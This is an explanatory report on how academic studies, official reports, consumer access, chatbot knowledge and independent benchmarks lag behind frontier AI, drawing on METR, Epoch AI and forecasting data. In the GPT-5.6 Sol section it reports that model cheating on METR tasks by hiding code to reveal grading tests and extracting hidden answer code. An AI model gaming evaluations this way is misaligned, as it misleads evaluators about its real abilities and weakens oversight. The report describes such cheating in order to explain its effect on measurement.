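Gringras and Salahshoor write that a study's conclusions are not necessarily wrong because it tested models behind the frontier. They did not repeat any of the experiments, so they cannot say which conclusions would change with a better model.

Iacono suggests that how long a finding stays valid depends on the type of claim. An accuracy score, or a statement that AI cannot do something, may be out of date after the next release. Findings about whether students trust an AI tutor, or how a hospital fits AI into its routines, may last longer. Unfavourable findings also tend to expire sooner, because a better model can usually do what an older one could, but readers learn much less about the new model from an older one's failure.

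The audit also tested whether papers with unfavourable conclusions had used models further from the frontier, and found no sign that they had. After adjusting for field, year and journal, the gap to the frontier was 0.29 points smaller in the unfavourable papers, with a 95% interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. Critics of AI thus do not seem to have reached their conclusions by picking weaker models. The average may hide differences, as unfavourable papers were 0.90 points further behind in journals and 1.72 points closer among preprints, though some such differences would arise by chance. The audit compared different papers on different tasks, so it leaves open whether a frontier model would have overturned the unfavourable conclusions.

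An Oxford study of medical advice, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, shows how hard it can be to judge progress in frontier AI from academic studies. According to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, the researchers found that AI often gave people wrong health advice, mostly because of how those people asked their questions. Participants had used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. GPT-4o had come out in May 2024, 21 months before the study was published. By then, ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.2, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

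A newer model might be better at asking people for the details they leave out, or people might keep getting poor advice for the same reasons. Only a new trial could settle this. The researchers registered their study in advance, and the paper names the models they tested. People who cite the study as proof that AI gives bad medical advice leave out which models were tested.

Some research also goes out of date, even if it was correct and useful, because AI companies fix the faults it exposed. Axios notes that these companies seem eager to train their models in response to criticism.

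### How long scientists keep using a model

Researchers also use language models as tools, for example to sort documents or extract data. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracks 62 models through 108,514 papers that cite them, and identifies those that used the models in their methods. Use of a model typically rises after its release, peaks and then declines. Use peaked four years after release for models from 2019, two years after for models from 2022, and 18 months after for models from 2023.

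She defines a model's lifespan as the time during which its yearly use stays above half of its peak. Lifespans fell by 23% with each later year of release. Part of this decline could be an artefact. Her data end in 2025 and she leaves out models whose use was still rising, so a recent model can be included only if it peaked early. But the trend weakened only modestly when she required models to have a longer record.

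Scientists are replacing the models they use sooner, but the models in their papers are falling further behind because companies release new ones faster still. OpenAI released GPT-4o only 14 months after GPT-4, less time than the average 2023 model took to reach its peak use in science.

Researchers who use a model as a tool can sensibly stay with an old one, since switching halfway through a project makes results harder to compare. But if the company withdraws it, nobody can repeat the work exactly. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) gives a sense of how much research is exposed to this risk, with its count of specific models mentioned in biomedical abstracts rising from 9 in 2022 to 4,570 in 2025. Some of those are open-weight models, which researchers can keep running indefinitely.

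### A checklist for authors

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. They want journals to reject any paper that does not report three of the items: the exact model version, whether the claim is about frontier AI or a lesser class of model, and whether reasoning was on. Reporting all three would take about two sentences. The test date is on the full list but is not one of the three, which is odd because much of the audit's own uncertainty comes from missing dates. In a separate specification for the checklist, the grounds for rejection are instead a missing version or test date. Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two.

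A checklist helps only if journals enforce it. Reporting guidelines for medical trials already require authors to identify the model, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that authors had not done so precisely enough in half of the 58 randomised trials the researchers could check.

Better reporting also leaves the lag unchanged. To shorten it, Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can switch to a newer model partway through. Iacono thinks repeating a whole study after every release would be wasteful, and suggests that authors retest only the claims a new model is likely to change. Cost may be another obstacle, so Gringras and Salahshoor propose that research funders pay for access to the best models, though they do not know how much difference this would make.

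### The International AI Safety Report

Official reports are subject to the delays of the research they draw on. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD back the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues issued the first of its interim "Key Updates" on 15 October 2025, nine months after the January edition.

In those nine months, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to 25%. These gains came largely without bigger training runs, which matters to governments that use the size of a training run to decide which models to regulate.

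The news about safeguards was arguably more urgent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released models with stronger protections. OpenAI, for example, could no longer rule out that its new models would help someone make a biological weapon. An official who relied on the January edition would have missed this. Capabilities were rising by 12.5 ECI points a year, so the official would also have been about 9 points behind on them, nearly as far behind as the model in the median academic paper.

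More frequent updates work better for benchmark scores, which are available within days of a model's release, than for evidence of effects on productivity and revenue. Bengio and colleagues point out that these effects take time to appear, and that researchers then need more time to collect and analyse the data.

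## The GPT-5 launch and what ordinary users can reach

Most people judge AI by using it, and far more use ChatGPT than read studies or official reports. About 700 million people used it weekly in July 2025, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI released GPT-5 to them. Within about a week, the general story was that the model was disappointing and AI was approaching its limits.

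### What users met

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users who wanted a model that reasons at length before answering had to use a menu to switch from GPT-4o to one such as o3. GPT-5 instead determined automatically whether a question needed reasoning. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* notes many reports that it often got this wrong. A person with a hard question could therefore get a quick answer and take it for the best that GPT-5 could do.

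OpenAI had also removed older models that people had grown attached to, changed the chatbot's personality and cut paying users' limits. Fast Company (2025) describes confusion and anger after weeks of hype. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things", as quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*.

The name GPT-5 made the reception worse. OpenAI had led people to expect that a new GPT number meant a much bigger model trained with far more computing power, but GPT-5 was not significantly bigger than its predecessors. Transformer suggests that OpenAI could have avoided the bad headlines by giving the name to o3.

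Three days after the launch, Altman published the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day (reproduced in Dataconomy (2025)). It had risen from less than 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan. The blogger Simon Willison took the figures to show how few people had used the old menu to upgrade from GPT-4o (Willison (2025)). The share of free users who had ever tried a reasoning model before GPT-5 must have been higher than the daily share, though Fast Company reported it as just 1%.

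About 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying in July 2025, according to Business Standard's *ChatGPT likely to have 220 mn paying subscribers every week by 2030* (2025). If free and paying users were equally active and all paying users had Plus, at most 1.3% of users used a reasoning model on a typical day before GPT-5 launched, and about 8% did afterwards.

How much better GPT-5 was depended on what a person had used before. The scores below come from Epoch AI's 2026 table.

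| Earlier OpenAI model | ECI | Points below GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.4 | 20.6 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.3 | 2.7 |

People who followed AI closely had probably been using o3 for months, so they gained less than 3 points. Someone who had only used GPT-4o stood to gain about 20, but that figure applies only when GPT-5 reasoned, because Epoch AI tested it at medium and high reasoning effort. GPT-4o users were therefore the most exposed to GPT-5's faulty automatic selection.

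### The talk of a slowdown

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said after the release that this might be the "best case scenario for AI". He said the leading models were clustering around similar benchmark results and called apocalyptic predictions of job losses overhyped. Transformer expressed concern that the launch would give officials like him a false sense of security, though Sacks may well have held these views before it.

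He was right about the clustering. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were all about 3 points below GPT-5. But companies can stay level while all advancing quickly, so clustering is not evidence of a slowdown.

The size of the improvement was better evidence for the sceptics. GPT-5 came out just under four months after o3. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the long run. At that pace, it should have risen by 3.9 points between the two releases, but it rose by 2.7. The scores are imprecise, with uncertainty intervals of 144 to 154 for o3 and 146 to 158 for GPT-5.

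Anyone who checked this in the autumn of 2025 would have reached the opposite conclusion. In Epoch AI's October table, o3 scored only 144.2, so GPT-5 was 5.8 points ahead, a gain well above the usual pace. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so later benchmark results can change an older model's score. An outsider who cited the October table against the sceptics was therefore more confident than the later data justify.

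According to Transformer, GPT-5 fitted the existing exponential trend in METR's time horizon perfectly. But METR had just published research on code written by AI agents from early 2025. The code often worked but could not be used as it was, because of poor testing, formatting or general quality. Automatic scoring may therefore overestimate how useful an agent is in practice, and a model can stay on METR's trend without saving its users as much work as the trend suggests.

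Second Thoughts raised a different objection. Its author had drafted a list of thoughts about the path to human-level AI before the launch, and GPT-5 was so "uneventful" that he changed none of them. He added only that the best AI could solve doctoral-level problems in mathematics and science but could not reliably tell which questions deserved thought.

These observations about GPT-5 held up better than the prediction that progress would stall. The sceptics had noticed a real slowdown, but it lasted one summer. By 23 April 2026, the best public score on the ECI had risen from 150 to 159.4, for GPT-5.5 Pro, a pace of about 13 points a year. The time horizon of the best model METR had tested also kept growing. According to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), it doubled slightly more than twice in a year, from 41 minutes for o1, the leading model at the end of 2024, to 2 hours 53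 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### Free and paid access in 2026

OpenAI's products in the autumn of 2026 show how much a user's view of AI can depend on price. The table combines details from Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*, Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users, Adds New 'Intelligent UI'*. Luna is the smallest of the three GPT-6 models, and Astra is the flagship. Work is OpenAI's product for longer tasks, and Codex is its product for programming.

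| Plan | Best model in ordinary chat | Best model in Work and Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna, in the desktop app |
| Plus ($20 a month) | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, about 5 to 45 messages per five hours |
| Pro ($100) | GPT-6 Astra, up to 50 messages a week | GPT-6 Astra, about 25 to 225 messages per five hours |
| Pro ($200) | GPT-6 Astra, up to 200 messages a week | GPT-6 Astra, about 100 to 900 messages per five hours |

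Few people reach the lower rows. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI said that more than 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, out of more than 1.2 billion weekly users (Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026)). That is about 8%, up from between 6% and 7% in February, when ChatGPT had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million business users out of 900 million weekly users. Reports from that time often give a lower figure because they count only consumers, as with the "more than 5%" in eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*. If OpenAI's total includes subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan, some paying customers also get the same model as free users.

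Models from earlier in 2026 give a rough idea of how far behind free users are. Epoch AI scores the full GPT-5.4 at 156.1 and its mini version at 148.7, a difference of 7.4 points, or about seven months of progress at the recent pace. But small models also improve quickly. In OpenAI's own tests of factual accuracy, Luna at its higher effort levels matched GPT-5.6 Sol, which paying users were using in August.

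A model's performance also depends on its reasoning setting. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.0 without extended reasoning and 142.4 with it. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol at very high effort did better than GPT-6 Astra at low effort. A customer with access to the best model could therefore get worse results than someone using a cheaper model at a higher reasoning setting.

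By August 2026, users could reach reasoning more easily than before GPT-5. That month OpenAI gave free users a "Think" button and paying users a slider with four levels, according to Business Today's *OpenAI rolls out GPT 5.6 Luna as default ChatGPT model*. Model names were still a problem. In ordinary chat, the menu lists GPT-6 Astra as GPT-6 Pro, so a subscriber may not know that it is the model in the news.

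No subscription gives users access to two further levels. Restricted programmes, such as the one for Claude Mythos Preview, admit only selected organisations, and some models are never released outside the company that built them.

Access and usage figures can only show what people had the chance to see. To measure how accurate people's beliefs are, researchers would have to ask them whether current AI can do particular tasks, compare the answers with test results for the best public models, and record which model each person uses. Without that record, researchers could not distinguish people who are badly informed from people who accurately describe the weaker model they use.

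Personal impressions can also be too favourable. Second Thoughts compares AI to the computer animation its author used to watch at an annual conference. Each year the new films looked astonishingly real, and a year later he would laugh at how cartoonish the hair had been. Users impressed by a new model may likewise miss its flaws until a better one arrives.

### Programming agents

In December 2025, Transformer argued that AI had made astonishing advances that year, but that these had become less visible to most users. It cited a press report that OpenAI was finding better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user. Someone asking for a film recommendation was already getting a good enough answer. The advances were easiest to see in coding agents, which write and run software by themselves. Transformer considered these agents inaccessible to most people, including journalists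 and policymakers.

Usage data from 2025 support the point about visibility. Coding made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT use but 36.9% of Claude use, according to The Information. The ChatGPT figure leaves out people who used OpenAI's models through Codex or other coding apps, so it understates how much coding OpenAI's customers did. But it does describe use of the chat window, where most people encountered AI.

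By 2026 agents were spreading fast. By OpenAI's count, Codex had 5 million weekly users at the end of May and about 8 million by mid-July, and more than a million of them used it for work other than software development (The Next Web (2026)). "Inaccessible" was by then too strong a word. But 8 million is less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly user count. Newer agents also reach the cheaper plans late. OpenAI introduced its always-on personal agents, called dots, in September, extended them to Plus in December, and has not said whether free users will get them.

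OpenAI's own staff use agents far more than ordinary users do. Help Net Security reports that the median researcher there uses more than $600 worth of tokens a day at the prices outside developers pay, and researchers at the 90th percentile use more than $7,000 worth. $600 would buy two and a half years of Plus. The comparison is inexact because subscriptions don't charge by the token, but it suggests that insiders would see more of what AI can do even without unreleased models.

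### Open-weight models

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months and 8 ECI points, but this estimate depends on what counts as catching up.

To measure the lag in months, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model to date for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The four-month lag is the average over all the days. The gap in points is the average difference between the best score overall and the best open-weight score, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

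Eight points in four months would be 24 points a year, almost twice the recent pace of the frontier. The rates differ mainly because an open-weight model can pass the test for catching up while its estimated score is still lower. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the lag grew to six months, which implies 16 points a year.

The frontier also advances in jumps, so the lag in months depends heavily on release dates. From April to early August 2025, the top score rose only from 147.3 for o3 to 147.4 for Grok 4. On a strict comparison of scores, an open-weight model at 147.0 would not have caught up with o3, while one at 147.5 would have matched everything released before GPT-5, so a half-point difference would have changed the lag by almost four months.

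Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, plausibly because their developers optimise more aggressively for public tests. Another method measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given benchmark score and an open-weight model matching it. Applied to 17 benchmarks in 2026, this method gives a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

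The longer figure may be somewhat too high. Testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. Some developers of closed models have also had access to questions on supposedly private tests. Someone who judges AI by the best downloadable model is probably four to ten months behind the public frontier, and further behind companies' unreleased models.

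It is less clear whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and 7 points. The newer estimate is only slightly higher, and Epoch AI revised many scores between the two editions. The benchmark-by-benchmark method does show the gap widening on both public and private tests since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

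### Asking a chatbot about AI

A chatbot is a poor source on the state of AI unless it searches the web, because its model learned from text collected up to a certain date, called the training cutoff, and its developer released it months after that.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues measured these cutoffs in *LLMLagBench* by asking models more than 1,700 questions about news events from January 2021 to October 2025. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used a statistical method to find the months in which a model's scores dropped. GPT-5 averaged 1.86 on events from May 2024, 0.91 on July, 0.36 on October and 0.03 on December. When it came out in August 2025, it therefore had almost no knowledge of the previous eight months, including the release of o3. One of the strongest models the public could use in October 2024 was o1-mini, which Epoch AI scored at 136.8 a year later. If GPT-5 had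 described the frontier from memory, it could have placed the frontier about 13 points below its own score.

Asking a model for its training cutoff does not reliably produce the right date. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, while OpenAI lists July 2024. Company dates can be misleading too. The benchmark lists August 2025 as Anthropic's stated cutoff for Claude Opus 4.5, but the model's scores fell sharply on material from January 2025 onward, ten months before its release.

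Web search can supply newer information, but a chatbot may not search if nothing in the question suggests that its knowledge is out of date. Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model can then mix outdated facts into an otherwise sound answer. A question about "the best current models" is especially risky, because an answer that was correct at the training cutoff still sounds plausible a year later.

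## Independent testing at the limits of the tests

Professional testers should be harder to mislead than ordinary users because they know which model they have, choose its settings, and sometimes get it before the public does. But in 2026 the best models became too capable for several of the tests to measure reliably, including METR's time horizon, which many forecasts of AI progress rely on.

### How METR times people

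METR pays people with skills in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to complete its tasks as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says they have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it counts as a four-hour task.

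The people METR times get the same instructions as the AI and know nothing else about the project, which makes them more like new hires than employees who know the code. METR therefore thinks experts doing similar work in their own jobs would probably take less time. Witkin objects that METR timed very few people and that they were a biased sample drawn from its own peers.

The times are also noisy. In a March analysis, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual attempts are within about three times the task's true length. If METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length instead, and 80% of those estimates are within four times the true length. Long tasks depend most on such estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

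These errors don't cancel out for the longest tasks. A task is more likely to end up among the longest if METR has overestimated its length, so the tasks in that group are probably shorter than recorded. This inflates the time horizons of the best models in particular.

### From the curve to the time horizon

With h for the 50% time horizon and β for the slope, as before, METR's curve implies that a model succeeds with probability p at tasks of length

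t(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The term in brackets is 1/4 for the 80% time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. If β had been 1, the 80% horizon would have been 3 hours.

A small β means that success falls slowly as tasks get longer. By the same formula, Opus 4.6 would succeed at one in five tasks that take people about 120 hours. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it can't check this part of the curve, and the results on shorter tasks largely determine its shape.

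Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the fitting procedure accommodates those failures by flattening the curve, which raises a strong model's 50% horizon. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, a curve with a slope (β) of 1 predicts about one failure in 700 attempts at a one-minute task, while a β of 0.6 predicts about one in 50. METR tested this effect by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9.

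The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's January update increased the collection from 170 tasks to 228, and GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019, and METR got the same long-run figure after the update. But its estimate of the doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises a year's growth from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold. Someone who compared estimates from before and after the update could easily have mistaken the effect of the new tasks for faster progress.

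The larger collection did not last long either. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already described it as nearly saturated.

### Claude Opus 4.6

METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February and corrected it on 3 March. The curve-fitting software had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve too flat. This raised the time horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, so progress looked somewhat faster than METR's data implied. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

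METR then tried other reasonable ways of calculating the figure. The value in the first row is inferred from the size of the correction.

| Calculation for Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| February, before the correction | At most about 15 h |
| After the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR keeps private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

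The drop on private tasks could mean that Opus 4.6 had seen the public ones in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The drop came mainly from a few public machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised these. METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

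All of these values are within METR's corrected interval of 5 to 66 hours. But most of the alternatives METR tried gave lower figures, so people who quoted 12 hours were more likely to be overestimating the model's performance on such tasks than the interval alone suggests. The noise adjustment is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out that it should be zero.

People who repeat the numbers often leave out the uncertainty. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In January, one of the original paper's main authors had complained in a note from METR (2026) that many people overstated the precision of the measurements. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* wrongly warned that the test covered only 14 samples. METR was using 170 tasks at the time, 14 of which took people between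 one and four hours.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 8 May, METR published a time horizon estimate of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, so the time horizons alone could not establish that Mythos Preview was the better model, though other tests could, including Anthropic's own index.

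An outsider who read "at least 16 hours" as 16 hours would probably have underestimated the model. People made the opposite error with Opus 4.6, where they took an unstable estimate too literally.

METR says that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because runs crash, tasks need repairs and people have to check suspicious successes. It publishes a result only once the model is public and it is confident in its estimate, and it does not promise to cover every important model. In August its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. Gaps like these can make progress at the frontier appear to have stopped on a chart when testers have not measured the latest models.

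### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. The model sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it, and on one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate (2026) depends almost entirely on how one scores these attempts.

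| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count it as success | Over 270 h | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

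Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, but counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and noted that the wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The judgement was sensible, but it was not an independent measurement. Inferring a model's capabilities from the trend is also least reliable when the trend is changing, which is when outsiders most need a measurement.

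OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### The November update

In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues say the capabilities of public models are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, such as scoring philosophical arguments, at which the models did worse than people.

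The longer tasks should make the upper part of the curve less dependent on assumptions, but timing people on them is expensive, and METR may have to estimate more of their lengths. Open-ended tasks are closer to real research, but people have to judge the results, which is slower and harder to reproduce than an automatic check. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

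### Two scores on one day, and wrong answers in the key

The harness can affect a score as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing which information the model has available during a long task.

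The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other companies' models, since they can all use the standard harness. But that score underestimates what Astra can do with software designed for it. Comparing the 99.9% with an older model's standard score overstates Astra's improvement, because part of the gain came from the harness.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of its FrontierMath test after finding errors in 42% of the problems. If an answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. If every error had caused the test to reject correct answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%. The actual effect was probably smaller, because an error in a problem does not always change its answer.

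Such errors usually make models look worse than they are. The effect grows as models improve, because a weak model would have failed most of the faulty problems anyway, so progress can appear to level off near the top of the scale. The 2025 scores in the International AI Safety Report's interim update came from the uncorrected version. Comparing them directly with scores from the corrected version would mix gains in mathematical ability with the effect of the corrections.

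### A few days before release

Outside testers often have little time with a model before its release. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the testing times that companies and testers had made public. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and the blogger only spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The table below gives a selection.

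| Model | Release | Tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
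| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks, or 20 business days, before release, but miclchen found no documented case of a longer period for any other recent model. A tester given three working days could not complete the one to two weeks of work that METR describes as typical for measuring a time horizon.

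Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received versions of Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January. It declined to give a formal assessment before the launch on 5 February because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. So when outsiders see no warning from a tester, the tester may not have reached a conclusion.

Short tests probably underestimate what a model can do, because testers have less time to find the best prompts and tools. Testers may also receive an earlier, weaker version than the one the company releases.

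The list covers only models for which someone published a duration, and many other models had outside tests of unknown length. The missing cases could bias the list in either direction. Companies have a reason to leave out embarrassingly short tests, but testers have a reason to mention them, because a short test explains the limits of their results. METR, for example, wrote that it tested o3 in "only three weeks". The apparent fall from weeks to days is also unreliable because the durations come from different testers doing different kinds of work.

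Testers with early access to new models can still underestimate how fast AI is improving. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has had to revise its estimate of how quickly the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete is doubling. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the newest models were again above the institute's trend. When progress speeds up, a trend fitted to earlier models is too low for later ones. Officials who planned around the earlier estimate would have expected dangerous hacking abilities later than they should have.

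### Test scores and practical work

Critics often object that even an accurate score overstates what AI can do at work. Witkin points out that METR's original tasks rarely punished mistakes or required careful use of a limited resource, and never involved dealing with other agents.

Claude Opus 4.5 illustrates Marcus's objection to the 50% success rate. The Decoder reported that the model set a record in late 2025 with a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Someone who needed reliable results would have noticed little improvement.

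Evidence from real research became available in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The agents' 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably between two and four hours. METR's usual scoring had given GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, a horizon of 11.3 hours.

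Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents often needed close supervision because work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct.

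In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses this data to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it are badly misleading. He calculates an 80% time horizon for real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and broken tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from capability scores were 33 and 41 times as high, respectively.

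Those ratios compare real work with time horizons that nobody measured. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is Mythos Preview's, at about 4 hours, or 15 times OpenAI's figure. Some of that difference comes from the unit of measurement. METR times people who are new to the material, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume such experts and the full factor of ten applies, the gap shrinks to 1.5-fold. But OpenAI's agents in October probably used newer models than Mythos Preview, and comparing results from the same model might show a wider gap.

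Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. At lower success rates, however, the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle more than doubled in seven months. They completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of tasks twice as long by October. Both findings can be true if agents are getting much better at long tasks but still make mistakes on short ones. OpenAI's staff may also have given agents different kinds of tasks as their trust grew, which would make both trends harder to interpret.

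METR has tried to avoid the pass mark by comparing costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The task came from a public contest in which volunteers had already found dozens of improvements. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain. With budgets of up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 achieved a gain of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The models were cheaper than people only at small budgets, $3,300 at most. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain, partly because the volunteers had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

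## Forecasting panels scored against events

A forecast with a number and a deadline is easier to check than a general impression that AI is moving quickly or slowly, and five sets of such forecasts now have at least some outcomes. The oldest is a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt began in August 2021. He reviewed its second year in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament in 2022 and scored its first results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which consists of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting many kinds of events) and members of the public.

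The AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, AI 2027, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Date asked | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Contest: best score on MATH (contest mathematics), June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
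| August 2021 | Contest: recognising images altered to fool the model, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too high |
| 2022 | Tournament: AI reaches olympiad gold by 2025 | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Happened in July 2025 | Too low |
| Around the start of 2025 | AI Digest: Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Same survey | OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
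| Same survey | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Same survey | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
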